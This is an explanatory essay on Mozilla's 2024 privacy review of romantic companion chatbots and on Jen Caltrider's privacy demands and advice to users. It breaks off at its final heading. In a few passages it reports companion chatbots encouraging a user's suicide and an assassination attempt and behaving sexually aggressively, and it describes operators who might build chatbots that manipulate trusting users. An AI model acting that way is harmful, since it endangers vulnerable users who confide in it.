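# Jen Caltrider's case for consumer protection and regulation of AI chatbot apps

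## Jen Caltrider, Mozilla's consumer guide and the 2024 review of romantic chatbots

Jen Caltrider is a privacy researcher who created *Privacy Not Included, a consumer guide to the privacy and security of apps and connected devices. The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, publishes the guide. In February 2024 the guide covered companion chatbots, which are AI apps designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Caltrider's team reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and gave all of them a warning label. Much of Caltrider's case for better company conduct and stronger privacy law starts from that review, so the case depends partly on the team's methods and what the review's numbers mean.

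Caltrider came to privacy work through journalism. In a biography below a joint article for Mozilla, they describe "a rather unplanned stint" on a master's degree in artificial intelligence, during which they found they were better at telling stories than writing code. They went on to cover technology at CNN and later created the guide. It began in 2017 with connected toys, gadgets and smart home products, according to Mozilla's *Why We Made This Guide*. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, lists Caltrider as founder and program director on its page *Jen Caltrider*.

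Caltrider's present role is less clear. In May 2026, CleanTechnica's *Mozilla Foundation Condemns Data Collection By Cars*, drawing on a BBC report from the same month, introduced Caltrider as "a privacy analyst who led Mozilla's research". The past tense could mean that Caltrider has left Mozilla, or only that the research dated from 2023. In July 2026, Mozilla's *CrushOn.AI* (2024), one of the guide's 11 chatbot reviews, still carried its original date of February 7, 2024. Other parts of the guide may be more recent, but its chatbot findings are best read as a description of the apps in early 2024.

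### How a review works

The researchers use information a shopper could find before buying, but they have more time and expertise than most shoppers. They read privacy policies, company websites, news reports, research papers, app store listings and customer reviews. Mozilla's *About our Methodology* explains that they do not buy products and test them in a lab. They also email each company questions about the product and its security at least three times, starting at least 30 days before publication.

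A "ding" is a mark against a product, and four kinds count towards the warning label:

- **Data use:** the company sells users' data, for example, or collects more than it needs for general business purposes.
- **User control:** users have no clear way to delete their data, or the company does not explain how long it keeps it.
- **Track record:** the company has a history of breaches, leaks or other failures to protect users.
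- **Security:** the team cannot confirm that the product meets Mozilla's Minimum Security Standards. These are encryption, automatic security updates, strong passwords (where the product uses passwords), a system for managing vulnerabilities and an accessible privacy policy.

Mozilla normally gives a product the label after two dings, though in rare cases one is serious enough. Mozilla's *How to Use This Guide* has a stricter rule, under which a product gets the label whenever Mozilla can't confirm its security. At least one chatbot, EVA AI, might have escaped the label under the two-ding rule. It was the only one of the 11 apps without a data-use ding, and Mozilla's *EVA AI Chat Bot & Soulmate* (2024) reported no known data breaches and quoted a policy that gives users a right to delete their data. Its plain failure was security, since the team signed up with the password "1111".

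If neither the company's reply nor the team's own research shows whether a product meets one of the five security requirements, the team records the product as not meeting the standards. That is reasonable in a shopping guide, because a buyer cannot confirm the point either. But it means "failed" can describe either an app known to accept a one-digit password or an app whose maker has published nothing about encryption.

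The data-use criterion is close to the principle of data minimization, the rule that a company collects and keeps only the data it needs to provide what the user asked for. A thermostat that asked for users' photos and voice would clearly break that rule, but the rule is harder to apply to companion chatbots. In their joint article, Caltrider, Misha Rykov and Zoë MacDonald asked how anyone could measure "too much" personal data when taking in intimate details is the service. EVA AI's chatbot, for instance, told users "I love it when you send me your photos and voice."

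For the chatbots, the researchers went beyond reading company documents and created accounts, clicked through content and counted the apps' contacts with outside companies. These methods can show what a company has published, whether some basic protections exist and what traffic leaves the phone, but not what staff do with conversations once they reach the company's servers. Mozilla concedes that it often cannot verify a company's statements even when the company replies.

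### What the team found in February 2024

Mozilla estimated that people had downloaded the 11 apps 100 million times from the Google Play Store alone. Some of the businesses behind the apps had little public presence. Mozilla's *Mimico* (2024) describes a website that consisted of the word "Hi" on an otherwise blank page. In Mozilla's press release (2024), Caltrider said of the AI models that users "have almost zero control over them" and warned that bad actors could build chatbots to win people's trust and then manipulate them. The review did not measure this possible harm. TNW's *Don't trust AI girlfriends* (2024) attributes the manipulation warning to Rykov, but the press release attributes it to Caltrider.

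Ten of the 11 apps failed the Minimum Security Standards. The joint article's percentages work out to eight apps whose makers had published nothing on how they manage security vulnerabilities (73%), seven whose makers had published nothing clear on encryption (64%), and five that allowed weak passwords (45%). The password result is the firmest because anyone could have repeated the test. Mozilla's *iGirl* (2024) reports that the researchers logged in with "1", and Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) reports that they logged in with "11111111". The other two figures measure only what the makers had published, so an app could encrypt everything and still be among the seven. Mozilla's *Chai* (2024) gives the security verdict as "Unknown", but Chai is still one of the ten failures.

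The only pass was also based on documents. In Mozilla's *Genesia AI Friend & Partner* (2024), the researchers wrote that they "think" the app meets the standards, based on its maker's public statements. They also found that the app's Google Play listing contradicted its privacy policy. In the listing, the company declared it collected no user data and that data was not encrypted.

All but one of the apps "may share or sell your personal data", according to the joint article. That group includes companies that say they sell data, companies that share it for purposes such as targeted advertising, and companies whose policies were too vague for the researchers to rule out either practice. The researchers marked Genesia AI down for being vague about what it shares and with whom. None of this proves that a company sold anyone's conversations.

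Replika's maker, Luka, discloses that it passes website visitors' data, such as IP addresses and the pages they view, to advertising partners, and that this "may be considered a 'sale'" under some laws. In the same policy, Luka promises never to share conversations with those partners. Mozilla's *Talkie Soulful AI* (2024) records almost identical language on both points from the company behind Talkie. Chai's maker goes further in its user agreement, where it takes a licence to "sell, resell" and publish whatever users contribute, but in its privacy policy it denies selling users' information to third parties for their promotional purposes. Mozilla cautions that companies often write policies to keep as many options open as possible, including options they are not using.

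The same caution applies to the review's most alarming detail, CrushOn.AI's health data. The company lists prescribed medication, reproductive or sexual health and gender-affirming care among the information it may collect. Rykov told TNW that some apps "are highlighting their users' health conditions", which suggests an observed practice, but the evidence in the CrushOn.AI review is a policy that borrows its categories from Washington State's My Health My Data Act. The company may hold a great deal of such information, since people tell chatbots intimate things and it says it may train its models on the chats. It may also have copied the statutory list to be safe. Kia gave a similar explanation for mentioning drivers' "sex life" in its privacy policy, CleanTechnica reported. The carmaker said it had never collected such data and had included the term to comply with California's definition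 of sensitive data.

A heading in the joint article states that 54% of the apps "won't let you delete your personal data", but the text below it makes the narrower claim that only about half the apps give all users the right to delete their data, wherever they live. People covered by strong privacy laws may have that right anyway. But a right to delete "personal data" might not cover conversations, which some companies don't treat as personal information.

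The team also timed how quickly it ran into disturbing, pornographic or illicit material. On three apps this took five clicks and 15 seconds on average, and CrushOn.AI's website displayed such content on its landing page. Mozilla does not name the three apps in its press release, but they are presumably CrushOn.AI, Chai and Talkie, which carry a content warning in the joint article. The researchers observed this material themselves, but an average over three apps does not represent all 11.

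Under Mozilla's written method, a product gets a ding for untrustworthy AI when experts or trusted sources have reported that its AI is biased or otherwise behaves unethically. The ding does not count towards the warning label, because companies publish too little for a fair comparison. In the joint article, the researchers gave the ding to all 11 apps, citing the companies' lack of transparency and accountability and the risk to users' safety. But on the individual pages, the answer to "Is this AI untrustworthy?" is "Can't Determine" for Romantic AI, EVA AI, Genesia AI, iGirl and Talkie, so for at least these five apps the ding mostly means that Mozilla could not find out how the AI works. The answer is "Yes" for Replika and Chai, where the researchers could point to published reports that Replika chatbots had become sexually aggressive towards users and that a man had died by suicide after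 a Chai chatbot encouraged it.

### The tracker count

A tracker is code in an app or website that sends information about the user or device to third parties, often for advertising. The joint article reports an average of 2,663 trackers per minute, but this is probably the least informative number in the review because one app skews it. The article notes that Romantic AI alone accounted for 24,354. The next highest count was EVA AI's 955. If the average covers all 11 apps, the total is 11 × 2,663 = 29,293, which leaves 4,939 for the ten apps other than Romantic AI, or about 494 each.

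Even 494 looks high beside the counts in Mozilla's individual reviews:

| App | Trackers reported | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic AI | 24,354 | 1 minute |
| EVA AI | 955 | 1 minute |
| Genesia AI | 500 | 1 minute |
| iGirl | 257 | 1 minute or 5 (the review gives both) |
| Talkie | 223 | 1 minute |
| Replika | 210 | 5 minutes |
| Chai | 58 | 1 minute |
| CrushOn.AI | 45 | 1 minute |

The seven apps below Romantic AI average about 321. For all ten apps other than Romantic AI to average 494, the remaining three, Mimico and two Anima apps, would have to average nearly 900, just under EVA AI's count. Mozilla may instead have left an app out of its average. If it averaged only ten apps, the nine besides Romantic AI come to about 253 each, which is closer to the "couple hundred" that Mozilla's *Romantic AI* (2024) calls normal. The median of the eight apps in the table is 240, a much better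 guide to a typical romantic chatbot than Mozilla's average of 2,663, although the periods do not all match.

The researchers were also almost certainly counting each contact a tracker made, rather than each separate piece of code, so one tracker sending data a thousand times would add a thousand to the total. Romantic AI's figure works out at about 400 a second, but its maker names only six analytics and advertising services in its privacy policy. In the text of the iGirl review, the researchers write of 257 "tracking signals", but in the data field further down they write "257 trackers".

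The number of contacts doesn't show what each one carried, and Mozilla acknowledges that some may serve legitimate purposes such as managing subscriptions. The destination can be more revealing. One of Romantic AI's contacts was with Zeustrack, a marketing tracker that received data in Russia. The researchers thought such transfers from the EU might breach European privacy law.

The data-use ding seems to have depended more on a company's wording than on its app's traffic. EVA AI had the second-highest count, including contacts with Facebook, but was the only app to avoid the ding. The researchers liked its privacy policy's promise not to sell or rent users' information. Further down, the same policy lists Facebook Pixel, Criteo and several other advertising services that may place cookies on users' devices.

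None of the companies answered Mozilla's requests for more information, according to the press release. They also did not immediately respond to Gizmodo, whose February 2024 article Zeus News reproduced. Mozilla adds a company's answers to its listing even when they arrive after publication, but the Romantic AI review includes no answers from the company and does not explain what the app was sending 400 times a second.

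## What Caltrider asks of chatbot companies

After the February 2024 review, Caltrider told Quartz that the makers of romantic chatbots "should provide thorough explanations of if and how" they train AI models on users' conversations. She said they should also let users control their data, for example by deleting it or opting out of training.

Caltrider gave a longer list of demands in 2023, when she and Rykov took questions on Reddit about their team's review of mental health apps. One person asked for a "cheat sheet" for companies that wanted a passing grade. In an answer signed "Jen C", Caltrider described two standards, a bare pass ("thumbs sideways") and the guide's "Best Of" status.

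To barely pass, a company must not share personal information with third parties for targeted advertising, and must give everyone the same rights to access and delete their data, wherever they live. It must also meet Mozilla's Minimum Security Standards and avoid a "terrible track record". Caltrider added that they appreciate clear privacy policies and companies that answer questions sent to their own privacy contacts, which many don't seem to monitor. Caltrider described these last two as preferences, but Mozilla's security standards require a working privacy contact.

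"Best Of" companies collect as little personal information as possible, sometimes none, and have excellent policies and records. Caltrider said there weren't many of them.

Some of these demands would cost a company much more than others. A firm with customers in Europe or California probably handles deletion requests already, so giving all users the right to deletion should be cheap, while ending targeted advertising can reduce revenue.

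Users need to be able to opt out before training happens, because deleting a chat from a company's servers doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Mozilla's *How to Protect Your Privacy from ChatGPT and Other AI Chatbots* says, with the hedge "pretty sure," that opting out keeps a user's prompts out of training, but companies may still train on information about the same person from elsewhere.

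### Genesia AI and Wysa

Two chatbots show that companies can meet many of these demands, though neither meets them all. Of the 11 romantic chatbots, only Genesia AI had a training opt-out, which Mozilla said "showed that it's a viable feature". To opt out, users had to send a "Data Subject Application Form" to Codeway, the Turkish company behind the app. Mozilla's reviewers applauded the option in *Genesia AI Friend & Partner* (2024) but wanted training to be opt-in.

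This is fairly weak proof. The reviewers found the opt-out in the privacy policy but did not report trying it. The app had no sign-up, so it isn't clear how Codeway would match an opt-out form to a person's chats. Codeway's terms and conditions also give it an "irrevocable" and "perpetual" licence to use whatever people type, including for training. Codeway may not use that licence for people who opt out, but users have no way to tell.

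Wysa, a mental health chatbot that draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, is a better example. It earned "Best Of" status in 2022 and 2023. Mozilla's *Wysa* (2022), updated in 2023, notes that people can use the app without registering. If someone types an email address or phone number into a chat, Wysa promises to redact it within 24 hours. A "reset my data" feature deletes everything the user has provided. In the Reddit session, a member of Wysa's staff said the company starts by asking what "bare minimum" of data it needs to deliver a good outcome.

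Even Wysa trains its AI on some messages after removing identifying details, and it may keep data for up to ten years unless the user deletes it. The table compares both apps with Romantic AI, based on Mozilla's reviews.

| Demand | Genesia AI | Romantic AI | Wysa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells users it trains on chats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training opt-out | Yes, by form | No | None mentioned |
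| Deletion for all users | Not confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps personal data from advertisers | Unclear | No | Apparently |
| Clear privacy policy | No | No | Yes |

Romantic AI's maker explains that it trains on "anonymous" chat data and requires users to consent if they want to use the service. Mozilla called this "honest, at least". The policy meets the demand for an explanation but gives users no control.

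Subscription income alone doesn't seem to explain Wysa's restraint, since Genesia AI charged about $15 a month and Romantic AI about $7 a week, and both apps still contacted marketing companies. The type of product may matter more. Wysa can coach people without knowing their names, while a romantic companion probably has more use for a long memory of one person's life. Wysa shows that a chatbot can hold sensitive conversations without collecting much other data, but it's still unclear how little data a romantic chatbot could work with.

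### What changed when Mozilla asked

The 2023 mental health review is the best evidence on whether companies respond to this kind of pressure. The team went back to 27 apps it had reviewed in 2022 and added five more. In an article for Mozilla (2023), Caltrider, Rykov and MacDonald counted about eight of the 27 that had improved and around 17 that were either worse or still "pretty bad". The other two were presumably Wysa and the US Department of Veterans Affairs' PTSD Coach, which both kept their "Best Of" status. Mozilla (2023) reported in a press release that 40% had got worse, or about 11 of the 27.

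Caltrider was encouraged, saying in the press release that sometimes the team only had to ask and that the few responsible apps "prove that it can be done right".

The improvements were mostly modest. Moodfit, Woebot and Youper tightened their password rules. Calm, Modern Health, Woebot and Youper made clear that all users have the same rights to access and delete their data. Recovery Record added a promise not to share personal data with third parties. The article names six improved apps and credits only Youper with changing how much data it collects. On Reddit, Caltrider said most of the improvements came from working directly with companies on things like their policy language.

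Headspace, BetterHelp and Talkspace were among the apps that had gotten worse or were still bad. Talkspace asked new users about their gender identity and sexual orientation, and whether they felt depressed, before showing them a privacy policy. It also reserved the right to use inferences from their answers for marketing. Sesame Workshop, which makes an app for children, changed its policy so that it could combine users' information with information from data brokers.

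Companies seem to have agreed most readily to requests that cost them little. Headspace, for example, earned its warning label for both targeted advertising and unclear deletion rights. Caltrider said in the Reddit session that Headspace had promised to review its wording on deletion, but she mentioned no promise about advertising.

Replika, which was new to the review that year, is the only companion chatbot the article singles out. The team called it "perhaps the worst app we've ever reviewed" and criticised its weak password requirements. Replika still accepted weak passwords in the 2024 review, and none of the companies behind the romantic chatbots replied to Mozilla, so there is little sign that asking companies to improve works in this market.

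A company's good conduct can also end when it is sold. Caltrider said almost every privacy policy they had read allowed the company to pass on personal information in a sale or merger. They gave the example of iRobot, a "Best Of" company that Amazon was then trying to buy.

### How much data is too much?

Mozilla usually asks whether a company collects more data than it needs. That test gives no clear answer for romantic chatbots, and Mozilla's *Happy Valentine's Day! Romantic AI Chatbots Don't Have Your Privacy at Heart*, by Caltrider, Rykov and MacDonald, offers no replacement. But a company can do several things with a message after receiving it, and most of them have little to do with the conversation.

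A chatbot has to receive a user's message to reply to it, however personal the message is, and there is no obvious limit on how much a user can volunteer. But companies also design these chatbots to ask, in the article's words, "endless questions". Asking about someone's day is part of keeping them company, while companies need a better reason to have a chatbot request photos or a precise location.

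Storing users' messages is harder to judge. Most users would be disappointed if a companion chatbot lost their conversations overnight, so it's reasonable for the company to store their history while they use the app, as long as they can delete it. That doesn't justify keeping a copy for years after they leave or using the history for other purposes.

Companies often tie these choices together. The law professor Theodore Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, settings and warnings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. These are general chatbots rather than companion apps, but people confide in them too. Christakis found that Gemini users who turned off wider reuse of their chats generally lost the ability to save them. At another company, users who agreed to let their chats be used for training had them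 stored for five years instead of 30 days, unless they deleted them. Christakis recommends separating the settings for history, retention and training, so that people can save a conversation without letting the company train on it.

A company doesn't need to train on a message to answer the person who wrote it. It could reasonably argue that training makes the chatbot better for everyone, and a small developer may have few other sources of romantic dialogue. These are good reasons to ask users for permission but weak grounds for requiring it, as Romantic AI does. Calling the data anonymous doesn't fully address the concern, because someone who describes a marriage, an illness and a job may be recognisable without a name.

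Advertising is the clearest case, since a chatbot can reply without it, but Caltrider's 2023 request covers only part of the problem. It asked companies not to *share* personal information with third parties for targeted advertising. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some US users, with personalisation on by default. If users also had the memory feature on, OpenAI drew on their past chats to choose the ads. A company can do this in-house without giving advertisers any conversations, and all five companies in Christakis's study promised, in some form, not to sell user data. Caltrider would probably object to in-house targeting too, having criticised Headspace for how it *used* personal information for advertising. The request should cover in-house use as well as sharing.

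### Would transparency stop a manipulative operator?

Caltrider's most serious argument for transparency is about manipulation. In the February 2024 press release, they asked what would stop bad actors from building chatbots that get to know their users, then using the relationship to make those users "do terrible things, embrace frightening ideologies, or harm themselves or others". Caltrider said this is why "we desperately need more transparency and user-control".

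The worry rests on the plausible assumptions that a companion chatbot learns what its user fears and wants, that the user comes to trust it, and that the operator can change how it behaves without telling anyone. In the Romantic AI review, Mozilla imagined a company that attracts people with non-judgemental girlfriends and later switches the AI to one that manipulates them. The joint article cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal as evidence that people can already use social media to manipulate others, and suggests that relationship chatbots could do "much worse more easily".

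But transparency offers little protection against a malicious operator. Someone who built a chatbot to radicalise lonely people would presumably publish a reassuring privacy policy. Deletion and training opt-outs also depend on the operator's honesty, and neither limits what the chatbot says next. At the very least, somebody outside the company would have to check its claims. In a later article on generative AI, Mozilla called for experts to audit AI systems.

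Transparency could do more about careless companies. The joint article cites the Chai user's suicide and a man who tried to assassinate the Queen after a Replika chatbot encouraged him. It says the companies "probably didn't want to cause harm", but asks whether their apps had protections against harmful content and whether those protections worked. Honest answers might expose a dangerous product before someone got hurt. Much of what the companies did publish served to protect themselves. Romantic AI, for example, made users acknowledge that they were talking to software "whose activity we cannot constantly control".

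### When companies disclose too much

Another objection to asking for explanations is that people can't use them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, told a congressional working group on privacy that disclosures "overwhelm consumers without providing meaningful protection". Nobody can read a long, technical policy for every app, and a reader who dislikes the terms can usually only go without the service. EPIC criticizes the whole approach of notice and choice, in which companies disclose their practices and users decide whether to accept them. It wants limits on what companies may collect.

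In an article on generative AI, Mozilla counted 18 links to privacy documentation for ChatGPT, including privacy policies, usage policies and terms of use. AI companies also publish technical papers on individual models and on the larger systems built around them. "I'm more confused than when I started!" Caltrider said. Mozilla calls the problem "transparency overload".

This is consistent with the statement to Quartz. The romantic chatbot companies had published almost nothing about training, and ChatGPT's maker had spread its information over too many pages, so users of either would struggle to find out what happens to a conversation. Still, Caltrider's demand for "thorough" explanations needs some care, because the most thorough answer could easily be a nineteenth document, which would make the information even harder to find.

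Christakis's findings show that a company may have to change little to satisfy that demand. All five companies disclosed that they train on consumer chats by default, and all offered some way to opt out. But *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* explains that at least two let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down click override the opt-out for an entire conversation without warning the user. Every company reserved the right to have people read chats, and reviewed chats could remain on file for up to three years after the user deleted them. Only Gemini's chat interface had a prominent warning about human reviewers. Christakis worked from public documents and screens, so the study can't show how often staff read conversations.

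There is evidence that users don't understand all this. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, only 5% accepted companies selling or sharing chatbot health data for purposes such as targeted advertising.

Disclosure is still useful if someone other than the user reads it. Caltrider said in the Reddit session that their team would read the policies on people's behalf, or as many as a "little three person team" could manage. Regulators and journalists can do the same. A sensible version of the demand would have companies put a short notice in the chat, where people decide what to reveal, and leave the detail for specialists.

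EPIC usefully suggests judging privacy bills by whether they would force companies to change anything besides their policies and terms. On their own, Caltrider's requests for clear policies and explanations of training fail this test. Her requests for a training opt-out, data deletion, strong passwords and a ban on sharing data for targeted advertising pass. These are the stronger requests, provided that users can't undo the opt-out with an accidental click and that deletion covers the copies kept for review.

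Christakis would go further with a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations, starting with health and wellbeing. By default, the company would not train on these chats or use them for advertising. It would delete them quickly and strictly limit staff access, partly through encryption and other technical barriers. Christakis points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't see the data, as a sign that this is feasible. Nearly every conversation with a romantic chatbot would belong in this mode. Users would have technical barriers protecting their data as well as the company's promise, though the mode wouldn't stop the chatbot from manipulating them.

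### Mozilla's trustworthy AI agenda

Several of Caltrider's demands follow from a programme that Mozilla set out before companion chatbots became a concern for the guide. Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) warned about invasive data collection, opaque systems and the power of a few large companies. In its *Introduction to the Theory of Change*, Mozilla based its response on the principles of agency and accountability. Agency means designing AI around people's control over their own lives, with attention to privacy, transparency and well-being. Accountability means holding companies responsible for AI that discriminates, abuses data or makes people unsafe.

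Caltrider's requests for explanations, opt-outs and deletion closely match the idea of agency, but what she asks fits accountability less closely. Refusing to excuse companies with terrible records puts some pressure on them, but a bad review can't force a company to fix anything or compensate anyone. Mozilla's plan leaves much of that to new and existing laws.

The agenda also includes aims that aren't among Caltrider's demands on chatbot makers. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (2024), Surman, Bdeir and colleagues put much more emphasis than before on open-source AI and competition with big technology companies. Neither would necessarily make a romantic chatbot more private, because a small company can build one on an open model and still send users' data to advertisers.

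*Privacy Not Included belongs to the part of the plan that relies on shoppers. Mozilla hopes that consumers will choose trustworthy products when they exist and demand them when they don't. Mozilla's *Generating Demand* cites a Cisco survey in which 84% of people said they cared about data privacy and wanted more control. But caring about privacy doesn't help much without a decent product to switch to, and Surman and colleagues conceded that consumers still lacked real choices in AI. Mozilla couldn't recommend any of the romantic chatbots it reviewed that February.

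## What Caltrider advises users to do, and how far it protects them

Caltrider, Rykov and MacDonald knew that people would use romantic chatbots anyway, so they ended their article for Mozilla with ways to stay "a little bit safer". Their most important advice was not to tell an AI friend anything you wouldn't want your cousin or colleagues to read. Caltrider and MacDonald later wrote a longer Mozilla guide to ChatGPT and similar chatbots. In 2023, Caltrider had already personally given some of this advice about mental health apps.

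Most of the advice is sensible, but a good deal of it works only if the company cooperates.

### Revealing less

The cousin rule offers the strongest protection because a company can't leak or sell what it never received. It is also the hardest to follow with companion chatbots, since many people use them to talk about things they wouldn't tell a cousin.

Luka now gives Replika's users much the same instruction. In Replika's *Privacy Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, Luka asks users not to share information about their health, sex life, sexual orientation, politics or religion. It also forbids them to share other people's personal data, which would rule out a lot of ordinary talk about family. Luka accepts that users may reveal sensitive information "incidentally". Where the law requires explicit consent, it treats users as having consented if they keep sharing such information after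 seeing the notice. Mozilla's advice protects users, but similar advice in a company's policy also shifts responsibility onto them.

For people who want to talk freely, the 2024 guide suggests using a chatbot without an account or signing up under an alias. This makes it harder to connect a conversation to a name, but it doesn't hide the user's IP address or identifying details in the messages, and the company may still train on the conversation.

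Companion apps are also making anonymity harder. For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) collected 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit communities over a year and found users objecting to ID uploads, selfie checks and demands for a phone number. Because they searched for posts about privacy, their study can't show how common these complaints are. Replika may also require a selfie or identity document to check a user's age, although Luka says it receives only the result. Such checks can help keep children out, but they are hard to reconcile with advice to use an alias.

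Limiting an app's access to location, photos, camera and microphone is more dependable, because the phone enforces the limits. The company can still estimate the user's city from an IP address, and it receives any photo the user sends.

### Passwords and sign-ins

A strong password makes it harder for someone else to log in and read the conversations, and updates fix known security holes. Neither limits what the company does with its copy or protects that copy if someone breaks into its servers.

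The guide advises against signing in through Google or Facebook, because that company and the chatbot company could then exchange information about the user. It makes an exception for Apple, whose sign-in can hide the user's email address from the chatbot company. Hiding the address helps because advertisers often use email addresses to recognise the same person on different sites.

### Limiting later use

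The guide describes ChatGPT's settings in 2024, and some have changed. The training opt-out is now a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning it off doesn't delete saved chats. Staff may therefore still review them, and hackers may steal them. Voice mode has a separate control, and people who use ChatGPT signed out must change the setting in each browser. If a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation despite the opt-out, a loophole that Christakis also criticised.

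Caltrider and MacDonald compared ChatGPT's temporary chats to a browser's incognito mode. OpenAI doesn't train on these chats or create memories from them, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days. But according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats can now draw on existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and the usual training setting applies.

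The guide suggested that paying subscribers turn off ChatGPT's memory, but this doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that saved memories are separate from the chats they came from. Someone who mentions an illness and later regrets it has to delete both, along with any file or connected email account that contains the same information. Choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete any of them.

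Deleted chats disappear from the user's account at once. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company permanently deletes them within 30 days, except for chats it has already separated from the user's identity or must keep for security or legal reasons. The legal exception applied in 2025, when the court in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI was preserving temporary chats too. The obligation ended that September, but OpenAI said in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it still held some data from April to September. OpenAI had fought the order, so even a company that wants to delete data can't always do so.

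Users find these controls hard to judge. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants said a training opt-out made them feel less protected than any of the other controls did. Some doubted that it would stop training, and its presence made people worry about how the company used their data. They preferred ways of deleting data, although deleting a chat can't undo training that has already happened. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a participant who planned to opt out but decided to keep sharing data after reading an explanation much like ChatGPT's own.

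### Telling Replika about a medical condition

Luka's current policy shows how much protection a user would get if they told Replika that they have epilepsy, then tried to opt out of training and deleted their account.

Luka stores the message and sends what it calls the minimum necessary data to outside AI providers, which generate the reply. Luka says it removes identifying details first and forbids the providers from training on the data. The chatbot may also save the condition as a memory. Staff may read the conversation if a safety system flags it, and Luka may use a small, anonymised portion of the user's messages to train its safety systems and improve the chatbot.

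Opting out of training is difficult because the policy lists controls for advertising and analytics but none for training. Users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and the UK can object, and Luka must then stop unless it has "compelling legitimate grounds" to continue, but an objection wouldn't remove the message or the memory.

Deleting the account does much more:

| Copy or use | Objecting to training | Deleting the account |
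| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation history | Stays | Should go, but the policy gives no specific deadline |
| Memories and diary | Stay | Luka promises deletion within 60 days |
| Copies held by AI providers | Unaffected | Luka requires prompt deletion anyway, with exceptions |
| Anonymised training data | May stop future use | Probably stays, since Luka can't link it to the user |
| Anything staff have read | Unaffected | Nobody can undo this |

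Luka still keeps proof of the user's privacy choices for five years, including any consent to process sensitive information. It keeps purchase records for ten years, with the customer's email address and the name on the invoice. The purchase records wouldn't include anything about epilepsy, but they would show that the person paid for Replika.

Removing only the app protects users much less. In the 2023 Reddit session with Caltrider, Rykov warned that this usually doesn't erase personal data. Luka may close an account after a year of inactivity if its owner has never bought anything, but it doesn't close paying customers' accounts for inactivity. Their text messages expire after 24 months, but a memory of the epilepsy could stay for as long as the account exists.

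A Replika user who wants everything erased can submit a support form. In its *GDPR Compliance Right to Erasure*, the company promises to respond within a month, but the user has to trust the company that the data is gone.

### What reaches other companies

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of this advice in *Tracking Conversations*. They created new accounts on 20 popular chatbot websites and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They recorded the traffic leaving the browser and searched it for the message, the test user's name and email address, and anything that identified the conversation. They also looked for scrambled versions of these details.

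Seventeen of the 20 sites sent information to at least one outside company, and 12 contacted advertising services. Fifteen passed on the conversation's web address or identifier, which lets the recipient connect separate pieces of information to the same chat. The address or identifier doesn't itself reveal what the user wrote, but some chat links might be open to anyone who has them.

Three sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, which records what appears on a page so that the website's owner can replay a visit. Clarity also received the test user's name and email address, because these were on the screen. Following Mozilla's advice on phone permissions and strong passwords wouldn't have prevented this. An alias and a hidden email address would have protected the user's real name and address, but Clarity would still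 have received the text of the conversation.

Seven of the services offered private chats, and the researchers found no names, email addresses or conversation content going to outside companies during any private session. The companies had presented private mode mainly as a limit on storage, training and personalisation, so users were also getting some unadvertised protection from tracking.

That is good evidence for one piece of Mozilla's advice, but the advice may not help many users of companion chatbots. Character.AI and PolyBuzz, the two services in the study best known for chatting with AI characters, had no private mode. Character.AI sent the user's email and IP address to outside services that monitor errors and test new features. The researchers didn't study mobile apps, and their sample included none of Mozilla's 11 romantic chatbots. They used Chrome, which lacks the built-in tracking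 protection of Firefox and Safari, so users of those browsers might have exposed less data.

### Reading policies and rewarding good companies

Caltrider also advises users to choose better companies. In the Reddit session, Caltrider told users to "vote with your dollars" and to search privacy policies for "sell" and "combine", or vague words such as "can", "may" and "could". In the Los Angeles Times' *Mental health apps may put your privacy at risk*, Caltrider recommended reading the policy before downloading an app, because some apps start collecting data moments after the user opens them. Caltrider added that the section for Californians is often the clearest, and that people should never download an app that has no privacy policy.

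These shortcuts work quite well on Replika's policy. Searching for "sell" leads to the California section, where the company says "We 'sell' and 'share' your personal information" through certain third parties and trackers. Someone who read only the reassurances near the top would miss this.

Searching a privacy policy is less useful when the company has left something out. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn each named some outside companies in their policies but not Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving the conversations. Eight of the 20 policies described only types of recipients or reasons for sharing, without naming the companies the researchers had observed. Claude's policy listed many of the outside companies on its site and described the data they received, so a quick search for worrying words could make it look worse than a policy that disclosed less.

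Policies also change after people have chosen a product. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that Anthropic had trained on Claude users' data only if they opted in. Under terms due to take effect in September 2025, it could do so unless they opted out. Someone who had picked Claude for its original default would have needed to notice the change and opt out.

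### Why Caltrider thinks users shouldn't have to do this

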